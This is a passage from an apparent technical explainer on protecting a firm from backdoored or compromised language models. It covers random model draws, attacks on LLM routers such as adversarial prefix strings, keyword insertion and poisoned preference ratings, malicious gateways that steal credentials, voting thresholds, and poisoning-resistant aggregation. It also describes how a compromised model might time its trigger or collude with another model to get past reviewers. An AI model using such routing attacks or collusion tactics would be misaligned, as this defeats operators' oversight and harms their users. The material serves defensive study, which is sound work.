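| Any 2 | 20% | 62% |
| Any 3 | 20% | 32% |
| Any 4 | 20% | 12% |
| Any 5 | 20% | 3% |

Fresh draws are safer only if the harm needs at least four of the ten steps, so their safety again depends on the danger function.

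The firm can improve on fresh draws by never picking the same model twice for linked steps. If three different models write, test and approve the login routine, two compromised models can't control all three steps. With independent draws, they would control all three with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%. Both results assume that a sound model at any step would stop the flaw. A sound reviewer sometimes misses one, so the real risk is higher with either method.

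Picking a new model at random for each step also exposes the firm's data to more models. If every step involves reading the same confidential file, ten draws from five models will expose it to about 4.5 of them on average.

The same arithmetic applies across tasks. If a firm draws a model at random for each task, the chance that it has given work to its compromised model is 89% after ten tasks and nearly 100% after a hundred. A random draw therefore protects a particular task that an attacker wants to corrupt, but it doesn't keep a bad model out of the firm's code for long. If many tasks use the same secret, the firm could draw one model for all of them, which keeps the chance of a leak at 20%. But an attacker who discovers which model was drawn then has a fixed target.

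### Retries, secrecy and the log

An attacker who can resubmit a request gets a new random draw each time, and has an 89% chance of reaching the compromised model within ten attempts. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a random classifier gets an input right with probability p, it gets it right N times in a row with probability p^N. If the classifier instead makes its random choice once and keeps it, it gives the same answer every time, so repeating the input doesn't help the attacker.

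Lucas and colleagues tested this on a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on what the image shows. As the number of attempts rose, accuracy fell when the defence used fresh noise and stayed level when it reused the same noise. The difference appeared even with the 100 noisy copies that the defence's designers used.

They also questioned how much randomness contributed. Another defence, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it, scored 88% under attack with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised the score to 83%, and three patterns matched the score with fresh noise. Adding noise to one classifier's input is different from drawing among separately built models, so this doesn't rule out random selection. But it suggests that a defender may need very little variety and can avoid giving an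 attacker a new draw with every attempt.

The firm can do this by tying the draw to the task. Its server could combine a secret key with the customer's account number and the task number, and use the result to select the model. A resubmitted or reworded request would then reach the same model, and the attacker's overall chance would stay at 20%. An attacker who can open ten accounts or ten tasks still gets ten draws, so the firm also needs to limit both and watch for near-identical requests. Repeated attempts also make low success rates in published tests less reassuring. At 8.17% per attempt, the rate for Llama 3 with randomised prompts, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 57%.

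The protection also depends on keeping the draw secret. Dbouk and Shanbhag's analysis assumes that the choice of classifier is independent of the input and that the attacker can't tamper with the choice. The firm's own server should make the draw with a cryptographic random-number generator or a secret key, not with something an outsider can guess, such as the time of day. None of the models should make the draw, since a compromised one could choose itself.

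The replies can still reveal which model was drawn, because classifiers like those Cai and colleagues studied can often identify a model from its text. If the firm draws once per task and the attacker can read the first reply, the attacker can wait for a task that the compromised model is handling and use the trigger only then. Drawing again at each step would hide which model comes next. The firm could also hide intermediate replies from the attacker, which would let it keep the single draw for tasks where one bad step is enough to cause harm and a single draw is safer.

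When the adversary is a misaligned model, it may well know that it has the task, because it is doing the work. The firm can still hide which model will review that work by picking the reviewer at random afterwards. A model that wants to get a flaw past a particular reviewer, or to cooperate with another compromised model, then has to act without knowing which model will read its code.

For every step, the firm should log the task, the model and its version, and the result of the draw. If one model later turns out to be compromised, the firm can start by rechecking the fifth of the work that the model did, along with anything built on it. Without the log, it would have to recheck everything. The firm can also use the log to check whether somebody has tampered with the draw. In 1,000 uniform draws from five models, each should come up about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 12.6, so a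 count of 260 for one model would be very suspicious. The log can also help the firm adjust the probabilities as it learns more about each model. But the firm has to keep the log away from the models and from outside users, at least until each task is finished, because anyone who can read it knows which model was drawn.

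## Routing requests to models, and attacks on the router

A random draw does not depend on the request, so the firm's weakest model may get a hard bug while its most expensive one corrects a spelling mistake. A router can match the model to the request, usually to save money. Several companies sell routers as a service, and OpenAI built one into GPT-5. But an attacker who can predict or influence the router's choice can decide which model does the work. A secret random draw prevents this.

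### How a router decides

Most research concerns a router that chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. Before either model answers, the router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to request q. It compares this estimate with a threshold α and sends q to the strong model if

P(strong model wins | q) ≥ α.

Otherwise the weak model answers. Raising α saves money but makes the answers worse. The deployer can set α from a sample of past requests. For example, setting it at the sample's median estimate sends half of those requests to each model.

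Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, divide routers into three types according to how they make the estimate. A similarity router finds past requests that resemble the new one and checks which model's answers people preferred, giving the closest matches the most weight. A classification router is a small model that has learned to predict the winner from the request's text. One version calculates a quality score δ for each model on the request and converts the difference into a probability:

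P(strong model wins | q) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ_strong − δ_weak)).

A scoring router uses a larger language model to predict how well a candidate model would do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested a version in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters predicts the weak model's mark on a scale of 1 to 5. The router's estimate is the probability that this mark would be below 4.

Some systems, called cascades, choose a model by evaluating answers instead of requests. They send each request to the cheapest model first, then try more expensive models until an answer looks good enough. A cascade is a poor choice for confidential work if the cheapest model may be compromised, because that model sees every request.

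### How routing changes the exposure

With a uniform draw, the exposure w is f/n for every request. With a router, it depends on the request:

w(q) = sum, over the compromised models i, of P(router sends q to model i).

Suppose the firm's router sends one ordinary request in twenty to the compromised model. The average exposure is then 5%, compared with 20% for a uniform draw. But if an attacker can word a request so that the router always picks the compromised model, w(q) is 1 for that request. The same request can also contain the backdoor's trigger.

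Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to steer anything. If the firm's router sends all login code to one model, compromising that model is enough.

### Altering the request

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked four open-source routers by putting a short string of tokens in front of each request. A search program built the string by changing one token at a time and keeping the change that most raised the router's estimate. One string worked on many different requests. When the attacker had a copy of the router, the strings diverted to the strong model between 73% and 100% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. When a string prepared on one router was used against another, the success rate on multiple-choice questions ranged from 16% to 82%. The string usually didn't affect the strong model's answer, so the user would have little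 reason to notice the attack.

Telling the router that a request was complex did not work well, because a classifier responds to words that appeared in difficult requests during its training rather than following instructions. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, added mathematical or programming keywords to requests about subjects such as writing and role-play, and changed the router's decision 98% of the time.

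Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the same four routers against attackers with three aims: raising the deployer's costs, giving its users worse answers, and sending harmful requests to a model with weaker safeguards. The strong model was GPT-4o and the weak one was Mixtral, an older open-weight model. The success rates below are shares of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the other model, and each range covers the four routers.

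| Aim | Attacker sees the router's estimates | Attacker has no access to the router | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost (maths questions) | 86–99% | 41–90% | Share sent to the strong model rose from 50% to 99.6% |
| Worse answers (maths questions) | 10–95% | 18–77% | Score fell from 38% to 15% |
| Weaker safeguards (harmful requests) | 9–92% | 10–63% | Harmful answers rose from 43% to 73% |

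At the third level of knowledge, the attacker had full access to the router's internals. The researchers could use this attack directly only on the scoring router. It moved 69% of maths questions to the strong model, but only 9% of maths questions and 6% of harmful requests to the weak one. It did worse on maths than the attack that used only the estimates, probably because the researchers had prepared its strings on open-ended questions.

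The figures for attackers with no access are probably too high for a real outsider, because the researchers used the four routers under test to pick out examples of difficult questions. They then had another model write attack strings with similar features.

Pushing requests towards the weak model is harder than towards the strong one, because extra text tends to make any request look more complex. On the scoring router, some strings meant to send requests to the weak model sent more of them to the strong one. A backdoored model with excellent benchmark scores would probably be the strong model in the pair, so the easiest attack on the router would send requests to the backdoored model.

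#### Tests of commercial routers

Shafran and colleagues also tried their strings on commercial services without knowing how the services worked. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the cheap model's requests to the expensive one and raised the total cost by a factor of about 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15% to 21%, though the service was already sending 82% of ordinary requests to the expensive model. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings moved every request from a Llama model to GPT-4o, raising the cost more than eightfold, and the others had no effect.

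Kassem and colleagues found that routers can weaken safeguards even without being attacked. One open-source router sent 96% of plainly harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral-7B, which complied with all of them, whereas GPT-4o refused them all. A likely cause is the router's training data, because nearly all the harmful requests it sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in that data. People who rate answers may also prefer a reply to a refusal.

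Amazon Bedrock's commercial router for Anthropic's models sent 90% of the harmful requests to the smaller model, and its router for Meta's models sent about 31%. The smaller Claude model may well have refused some of these requests too, so the share that received harmful answers may well be lower than 90%.

These services and models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. Keeping a router's design secret still looks like weak protection. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack on routers whose design is secret, in which the attacker prepares the text using a combination of substitute routers.

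### Corrupting the data behind the router

An attacker can also influence the router before it receives any requests. The four open-source routers were trained on about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 120,000 examples judged by a language model. Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, and a dishonest vote is hard to recognise because honest people disagree about which answer is better.

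In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) used false ratings to plant backdoors in routers. When a request contained the trigger, the router picked the attacker's chosen model up to 97.93% of the time. Neural-network routers were the most vulnerable and similarity routers the least. Lin and colleagues attribute the similarity routers' resistance to their having no learned parameters to manipulate.

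That evidence alone doesn't justify choosing a similarity router. Lin and colleagues aimed their best-informed attack on requests mainly at neural-network routers. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues optimised strings against the similarity router's own estimates, they moved about 90% of requests to the strong model. A similarity router also relies on past ratings, which an attacker can falsify. Suppose it finds 20 equally similar past comparisons between the two models, and the strong model won 12. Its estimate is 12/20 = 0.60, so at α = 0.7 it picks the weak model. If the attacker adds ten false wins for the strong model on similar requests, the estimate rises to 22/30 = 0.73 and the router picks the strong model. On a site with 80,000 comparisons, those ten votes would have little effect on the strong model's overall rating.

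#### Inflated ratings and descriptions

A provider can promote its own model by voting for it wherever a router's developer collects ratings, with no need to plant a trigger. Lin and colleagues cite two studies showing that voters can rig public leaderboards. Hiding the models' names during the vote only partly prevents this, because a provider can often recognise its own model's writing. Cheating is even easier if the router relies on descriptions that providers write themselves. In Cao and colleagues' test, choosing models by description kept out misaligned ones no better than chance.

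A model can be poisoned even if nobody has tampered with its rating. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained on preference data in which a tenth of the examples favoured answers hostile to AI. Both models' benchmark scores improved, but on new prompts one gave the attacker's preferred kind of answer 30% of the time and the other 7%.

The firm can avoid much of this manipulation by training its router on results from its own tests, scored by graders it trusts. If it also trains the router on customers' ratings, it should limit how much any one account can contribute and check whether a change in routing comes from a small group of accounts. These precautions won't stop the router from favouring a capable model with a backdoor.

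### Filtering suspicious requests

The strings that Shafran and colleagues first produced looked like gibberish, so a simple filter might catch them. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and a filter can reject any request whose perplexity is too high. On one router, such a filter caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. The researchers then changed their search to also aim for normal perplexity. At the same setting, the filter caught none of the requests altered with one of the new strings. The new strings still rerouted 51% to 100% of requests, depending on the router and the type of question.

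Zhang, Xu and colleagues took a majority vote of all four routers, but this barely helped. The attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because a string that fooled one router usually fooled the others.

The paper's own defence, RerouteGuard, is a small neural network trained to classify whether two requests are of the same kind. It compares each new request with four normal ones and blocks it if more than two of the comparisons suggest an attack. This takes about 0.009 seconds. RerouteGuard detected more than 99% of the altered requests after training on different strings from the same three attack methods.

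The paper gives the average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in its introduction but below 4% in its conclusion. On a separate set of genuinely complex questions, RerouteGuard was right 96% of the time, so it wrongly flagged about 4%. Even a 2.5% rate could be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 requests contain 100 attacks and produce about 2,500 false alarms, so about 96% of the flagged requests would be legitimate. The firm could send flagged requests to its most trusted model or to an engineer instead of rejecting them.

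Zhang, Xu and colleagues did test attackers who adapted to the filter. When the attackers could see only the probabilities that the router and the filter produced, none of their altered requests succeeded. With full access to both, they succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. An attacker with that much access could do better by trying each request on a private copy of the router and filter and sending only the ones that get through. The tests of RerouteGuard's effect on routing also used simple questions that the attack tried to push to the strong model, so they provide little evidence about harmful requests sent to a model with weaker safeguards.

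### Limiting what a misrouted request can reach

A more dependable approach is to keep the attacker's text out of the routing decision. The firm's own software already records which customer sent a request, which internal tool it came from and which part of the product it concerns. If the router uses only this trusted metadata, rewording the request can't change which model gets it. The firm must not count text chosen by an outsider as trusted, such as a file name in a stranger's code submission.

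The drawback is that metadata may reveal little about which requests are hard. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, consider a router that can't tell requests apart. The cheap model is right 90% of the time and the expensive one 99%, and the deployer wants 98%. The share φ that has to go to the expensive model then satisfies

0.90(1 − φ) + 0.99φ = 0.98,

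which gives φ = 88.9%. Even if the expensive model costs 25 times as much, routing reduces the bill only by a factor of 1.12. A firm that routes on metadata alone may therefore have to give up most of the savings that made a router attractive.

#### Restricting models by class of request

The firm can keep more of those savings by using metadata to sort requests into classes and allowing only the models it considers safe enough for each class. A router can still read the text of a request to choose among the models in its class. An attacker who fools the router can then only switch the request between models that the firm has already accepted for that work.

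In the earlier scanning example, one of the five models is backdoored, the firm can scan two of them, and the detection rate is 5/6. If only models that pass the scan may handle login code, the chance that the backdoored model is eligible is 2/5 × 1/6 = 6.7%. This is the highest chance of success that even an attacker with complete control of the router can have. If the three models the firm couldn't scan were also eligible, that attacker's chance would rise to 67%, because the attack would fail only if the scan had caught the backdoor.

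The firm should make this an absolute rule rather than only setting a target for average quality. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend stating directly which model must handle a protected class of requests. In their example, a cheap model is right on 99% of requests but always wrong on one kind of question about drug interactions. A router could meet a target of 99% overall accuracy by sending everything to that model, and every patient with that question would get a wrong answer.

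If a model has to read a request to classify it, that model is itself a router that an attacker can fool. The firm can limit the damage by letting the request's text move it into a stricter class but never a looser one. An attacker could then waste the firm's money by making simple requests look sensitive, so the firm would also need a spending limit for each customer.

The firm should enforce these restrictions on its own server too. When Shafran and colleagues tested the commercial router Martian in November 2024, it appeared to ignore the user's list of permitted models and send every request to the same one. They reported the apparent bug to Martian.

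#### Adding randomness

The firm could also ignore the router with probability λ and draw uniformly from the pool. If the attacker fully controls the router, the exposure is then

w = (1 − λ) + λf/n.

With one compromised model out of five, λ = 0.1 lowers w only from 1 to 0.92, and λ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.60. To lower w to 0.30, the firm would have to ignore the router 87.5% of the time. A little randomness therefore helps little when the whole pool is eligible. Randomness is more useful after the firm has restricted the class, because the remaining models are similar enough that choosing among them at random barely reduces quality. In the login example, choosing at random between the two scanned models halves the risk from 6.7% to 3.3%.

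Randomly varying the threshold α would be less useful. On maths questions, the best attack raised one classification router's estimate by an average of 87 percentage points, far more than any sensible variation in α could offset. The similarity router's estimate rose by only 1.6 points, but this was enough to send 90% of the requests to a different model, because its estimates for different requests are very close together. Varying α enough to offset even that small rise would also make most of the router's ordinary decisions random.

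### Gateways that can read and change everything

Many organisations reach their models through a gateway, such as OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway or Portkey. A gateway is software or a service that receives requests at one address and forwards them to several providers. Research papers often call gateways routers, though a gateway may only forward each request to the model the customer names.

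A gateway can be more dangerous than a compromised model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the customer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a separate one to the provider. The gateway can therefore read every prompt, reply and tool call. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) lists what a malicious or badly configured gateway can do with this access, including substituting a cheaper model, rewriting a reply and inventing usage figures.

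If all five of the firm's models sit behind one gateway, an attacker who controls it can alter all five answers, which is as bad as f = 5. Neither random selection nor voting protects against this. We calculated earlier that a majority of five independent models would be compromised with a probability of 0.12%. If the gateway has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls a majority of the answers rises to about 1.1%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the gateway.

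#### Reported compromises

The largest survey of malicious gateways, *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), tested 28 cheap gateways sold in online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid gateway and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen gateways used or tried Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one stole cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet. The survey did not sample well-known services, so these rates don't apply to them.

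*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that two of the gateways hid their behaviour. One waited for 50 requests before acting, and the other acted only when a coding agent was running without human approval on Rust or Go projects. A trial of 40 requests would have missed the first, and a trial in any other programming language would have missed the second.

Even a gateway with an honest operator can become dangerous if it uses stolen access or forwards requests through another party's poorly secured system. Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured decoys to see who would use them. The decoys handled two billion tokens of traffic and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running in a mode that executes commands without asking, so a malicious command could have run before anyone saw it.

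More recent tests of paid resellers found less outright malice but many irregularities. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed noticeably from the official model's, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. Four services returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the excess.

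Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 replies. But they tested only 20 services, and the sample wasn't random. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no malicious services would be consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. Their requests were also harmless and self-contained, so they might not have triggered an attack that starts only after credentials appear or a session runs long. When the researchers repeated the comparison of answers 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for seven of the 35 combinations of service and model, so a firm that checks a reseller once can't assume the result will still hold a month later.

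A firm that runs the gateway on its own machines no longer depends on a reseller, but it still depends on the gateway software. *Router-Side Injection* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP got malicious code into the LiteLLM package, which has about 95 million downloads a month. The code ran whenever a Python program started, stole credentials, spread to other machines and installed a lasting backdoor. The compromised package was available for about 40 minutes. At the average download rate, that would be about 88,000 downloads, though many of those would have been of an older version. A firm that installed only a fixed version it had already checked would have avoided this attack.

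#### Protecting traffic from the gateway

Encryption between the firm and the gateway doesn't protect against a hostile gateway. A digital signature from the provider on each reply would reveal any later change, but Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforces such a check between the customer and the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the gateway inside special hardware that proves which software is handling the traffic. This would stop the operator from secretly changing the program, but any flaw in the approved program would remain.

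In the meantime, the firm can limit what a hostile reply can do. Liu and colleagues evaluated three measures that need no help from the gateway: a rule that blocks any tool call the firm has not expressly allowed, a screen for unusual replies, and a log that nobody can alter afterwards. The blocking rule is the most useful for an agent that can run commands, because it stops the call before it does damage. The log helps the firm establish what happened, but it can't undo the theft of a password.

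If the firm relies on a majority vote, it should also connect directly to at least three of its five models. A compromised gateway would then control at most two answers and would need another compromised model to win the vote. The firm can also use the direct connections to check the gateway, by occasionally sending a model the same request directly and through the gateway, then comparing the answers, tool calls and bills.

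## Voting on answers that can be compared

A firm can count its models' votes only if it can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for a label such as "spam", a number, a decision to approve or reject, or a test result. A few lines of ordinary code on the firm's own server can then count the votes, and a model can influence that code only by voting.

### How many votes to require

Suppose the firm releases a piece of code only if at least t of its n models approve it, and that every uncompromised model judges correctly. The f compromised models can't force a bad release if f is less than t. They can't block a good release if the other models are enough to approve it without them, which means that t ≤ n − f. The firm gets both protections only if

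f < t ≤ n − f,

and a whole number t can satisfy this only if n ≥ 2f + 1.

With five models and one compromised, the firm can require two, three or four approvals. With two compromised, it must require exactly three. With three compromised, no threshold can both prevent bad releases and keep the compromised models from blocking good ones. Requiring all five approvals would prevent a bad release even if four models were compromised, but any single model could then block every release.

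Computer scientists often quote a stricter requirement, n ≥ 3f + 1. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) traces it to the Byzantine generals problem of 1982, in which some members of a group may lie and the rest must agree on a plan by exchanging messages. Suppose general A orders B and C to attack, but C tells B that the order was to retreat. B can't tell whether C is lying or A gave two different orders. With a fourth general, B would have three reports and could follow the majority.

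The firm doesn't have this problem, because its server collects one vote from each model and counts the votes itself. A compromised model can't send conflicting votes to the server and the other models. If it doesn't reply by the deadline, the server counts its vote as a rejection. So 2f + 1 models are enough even if the compromised ones send false votes. *The Six Sigma Agent* also uses 2f + 1, but it assumes that its models make mistakes but don't attack. A trusted server makes that assumption unnecessary, though an attacker who takes over the server controls every decision.

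### When sound models make mistakes

Now suppose that each sound model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that compromised models always vote for the wrong answer. If all five models are sound, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If one is compromised, at least three of the other four have to be right, which happens with probability

0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 94.8%.

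If two are compromised, all three sound models have to be right, and the figure drops to 0.9³ = 72.9%. This is lower than the 90% accuracy of one sound model, but the firm doesn't know which models are sound, and picking one at random would give the right answer only 54% of the time. A pool of 2f + 1 is therefore a minimum. With nine models and two compromised, the majority would be right 97.4% of the time.

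Honest mistakes also affect the choice of t. The table shows what happens when one of the five models is compromised and always votes the wrong way.

| Approvals required | Bad code released | Good code blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 34.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 100% |

Two approvals would be enough if uncompromised models never made mistakes, but here one mistaken approval, together with the compromised model's, would let a bad routine through. For login code, the firm might well require four approvals and have an engineer review the roughly one-third of good routines that the vote would block.

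*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Condorcet jury theorem to committees of models. Under the theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if each voter is right more than half the time. When a share x of a large pool is compromised and the sound models have accuracy r, the condition becomes (1 − x)r > 1/2. The pool can then tolerate up to about 44% compromised models at r = 0.9 and about 29% at r = 0.7.

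Sound models often make the same mistakes, which usually makes the vote less reliable. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, with each sound model right 99% of the time, and the rest are hard, with each right 54% of the time. Average accuracy is still 90%, but the majority of five is now right 91.5% of the time with no compromised models and 87.4% with one. With two compromised, the majority is right more often than it would be if errors were independent (80.8% rather than 72.9%), because all three sound models have to be right at once and shared errors make that more likely. These averages don't apply if an attacker can choose a hard question.

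The firm could also give better models more weight. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a model that is right with probability μ is ln(μ/(1 − μ)), which is negative when μ is below one half. In councils of three models, *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) estimated the reliability of a single corrupted member at about 0.18 and of the genuine members at about 0.65. Under this formula their weights would be about −1.5 and +0.6, so the corrupted model's support would be strong evidence against an answer. This works on a model that is persistently wrong, but a model with a backdoor would get a high weight for its answers to ordinary questions, and that weight could still apply when the trigger appeared.

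### Votes that limit poisoned training data

If the firm trains its own models, it can limit the effect of each poisoned example to one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into k separate parts, trained one classifier on each part and took the most common answer. A hash function, which turns an example's content into a number, assigns each example to a part, so adding or deleting one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

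Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning label c. The answer is guaranteed to stay the same after any

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + b_c′)) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions. Here b_c′ is 1 if label c′ would win a tie with c and 0 otherwise, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The formula divides by two because each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to its rival.

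Suppose the firm trains 50 classifiers to recognise suspicious code and treats a tie as suspicious. If 31 classifiers call a submission suspicious and 19 call it safe, then ρ = ⌊(31 − 19)/2⌋ = 6. An attacker who inserted six poisoned examples could at most produce a tie, which would leave the verdict unchanged. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers only three alterations.

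This method reduces accuracy because each classifier is trained on little data. When 60,000 images of handwritten digits were divided among 1,200 classifiers, each was right only 77% of the time, but their vote was right 95.9% of the time. For half of the test images, the vote was right and guaranteed to stay right after up to 448 insertions or deletions in the training data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder to classify, the vote of 50 classifiers was right 70.2% of the time, and the guarantee for half of the test images covered only nine changes. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee to five changes.

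The guarantee is much stronger when the attacker can change only the labels, because every classifier can learn from all the images and only the labels have to be divided among them. On CIFAR-10, this version was right 89% of the time with 1,000 classifiers, and for half of the test images the guarantee held against 392 changed labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors that depend on poisoned training data. If the vote on an input containing the trigger has a wide enough margin, classifiers trained on clean data would have given the same answer. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture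 is true, the original method is within a constant factor of the best possible, so there may not be much more to gain.

The method is impractical for large language models. A guarantee against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would need a winning margin of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models trained on separate data. The firm's five models don't even count as five separate votes, because their developers collect text from the same web. The method suits small classifiers that the firm trains itself, such as a router or a spam filter. The firm could also hash each contributor's name instead of each example. The guarantee would then hold against a certain number of dishonest contributors, however many examples each supplied, provided that an attacker couldn't open many accounts.

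#### Assigning examples by risk

Hashing spreads poisoned examples across the classifiers more or less at random. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, tried to do better by estimating how likely each example was to be poisoned, based on its distance from the boundary between the two classes, from its neighbours and from the centre of each class. One version spread the risky examples evenly, and another put the riskiest ones into a single classifier's training data, sacrificing that classifier to protect the rest.

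On a set of emails in which an attacker had relabelled some of the spam, the second version raised recall (the share of spam caught) by 0.02 on average over a single model, compared with 0.014 for hashing. When at least 6% of the data was poisoned, the gain was 0.047. But a variant that marked an example as risky if any of the three measures did lowered recall by 0.47. On a second dataset, of molecules, splitting the data lowered recall even when the researchers told the system exactly which examples were poisoned. Recall was 0.72, against 0.79 for a single model trained on the poisoned data.

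The gain on emails may be overstated, because Bena and colleagues tuned the risk thresholds separately for each of the two attacks they tested, and a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. The method also loses Levine and Feizi's guarantee, which requires that each example be assigned to a classifier based on that example alone. Here, one poisoned example can change the risk scores of others and so move them to different classifiers.

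### Agreement without a trusted counter

Two sound models may give slightly different numbers, so a vote on numbers has to allow for near matches. The simplest solution is to take the median. If five models estimate a cost at 41, 42, 43, 44 and 900, the average is 214 but the median is 43. As long as fewer than half of the models are compromised, the median lies within the range of the sound models' answers.

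*Dropbear* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2022) is a Microsoft Research design for a marketplace in which companies sell access to their models and nobody trusts a central server to count the votes. Each company runs its model on its own computers, called nodes. Every node answers the customer's request, and the nodes then exchange signed answers. Each node looks for the largest group of at least N − f answers that all lie within a chosen distance ε of one another, where N is the number of nodes and f is the maximum number that may be dishonest. It then signs the answers it accepts. The customer receives the answers with a certificate showing that at least f + 1 nodes accepted each one, so at least one of those nodes must be honest.

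Dropbear needs 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f dishonest ones, so it needs four if one may be dishonest. In a system of N nodes, a node can't wait for more than N − f answers, because f nodes may never reply. Up to f of the answers it receives may be false, and the remaining N − 2f have to outnumber them, so N must be greater than 3f.

Dropbear was tested with two groups of four image classifiers, and a label was accepted if at least two models gave it. The better group was right 79.9% of the time when every node was honest and 75.3% to 76.9% when one was dishonest. The weaker group fell from 70.0% to between 63.0% and 66.3%. Dropbear handled about as many requests per second as two earlier systems that didn't check for agreement, but it used four times as many machines as one of them.

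A dishonest node can still shift its answer by up to ε without being excluded. A smaller ε limits this, but if it is too small, the honest answers won't match and the customer gets no answer. The certificate shows only that the nodes agreed. If the same poisoned data had corrupted three of the four models, they could agree on a wrong answer and the certificate would still be valid.

### Experiments with language models

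In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), five copies of a language model voted on questions with known answers. The researchers corrupted some copies by adding a private message to the question that confidently recommended one particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the vote was right.

| Corrupted copies out of five | Llama 3.3, school maths | Llama 3.3, competition maths | Qwen3, school maths |
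|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 84.9% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 77.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 8.1% | 85.2% |

Llama's accuracy collapsed once a third copy was corrupted, as the threshold rule predicts. Qwen's accuracy fell much less because it often ignored the bad advice, and a vote of five corrupted copies was still right 75% of the time. With two corrupted copies, Llama did better on competition maths than it would if its copies erred independently. All three clean copies must then be right to win the vote. If each were independently right 84.9% of the time, all three would be right only 61% of the time. Copies of one model tend to solve the same problems, so all three are right together more often than that.

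*The Consensus Trap* also proves that no rule for counting final answers can reliably correct for a corrupted majority if it treats all models and all answers alike. Such a rule must handle a 3–2 vote for a wrong answer the same way as a 3–2 vote for the right one, so if it chose the answer with two votes, it would fail whenever the majority was right.

The proposed fix for this is to let the models influence each other before they answer. The five copies take turns writing short pieces of a single solution, so a clean copy can correct an error before the next copy continues. With three of the five copies corrupted, repeating this five times and voting on the results raised Llama's score on a set of algebra questions from 11.1% to 68.5%. But the corrupted copies had fixed instructions, and a determined attacker could use its turns to undo the corrections. The exchange can also lower scores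 when most copies are clean. With two corrupted copies of a Qwen coding model, it reduced the score on competition maths from 87.5% to 74.2%.

Some reported successes against a hostile majority come from tests with mild adversaries. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% accuracy with six of seven agents faulty. The group chose the answer with the highest average confidence, estimated from the models' internal activity. But the faulty agents were weaker models, and each task had only ten questions, chosen because weak models tended to get them wrong. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, a fully connected group was right on 90% of the maths questions and 30% of the safety questions. An attacker could also claim complete confidence every time. Because the rule uses the number of supporters only to break ties, one such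 model could override six honest ones.

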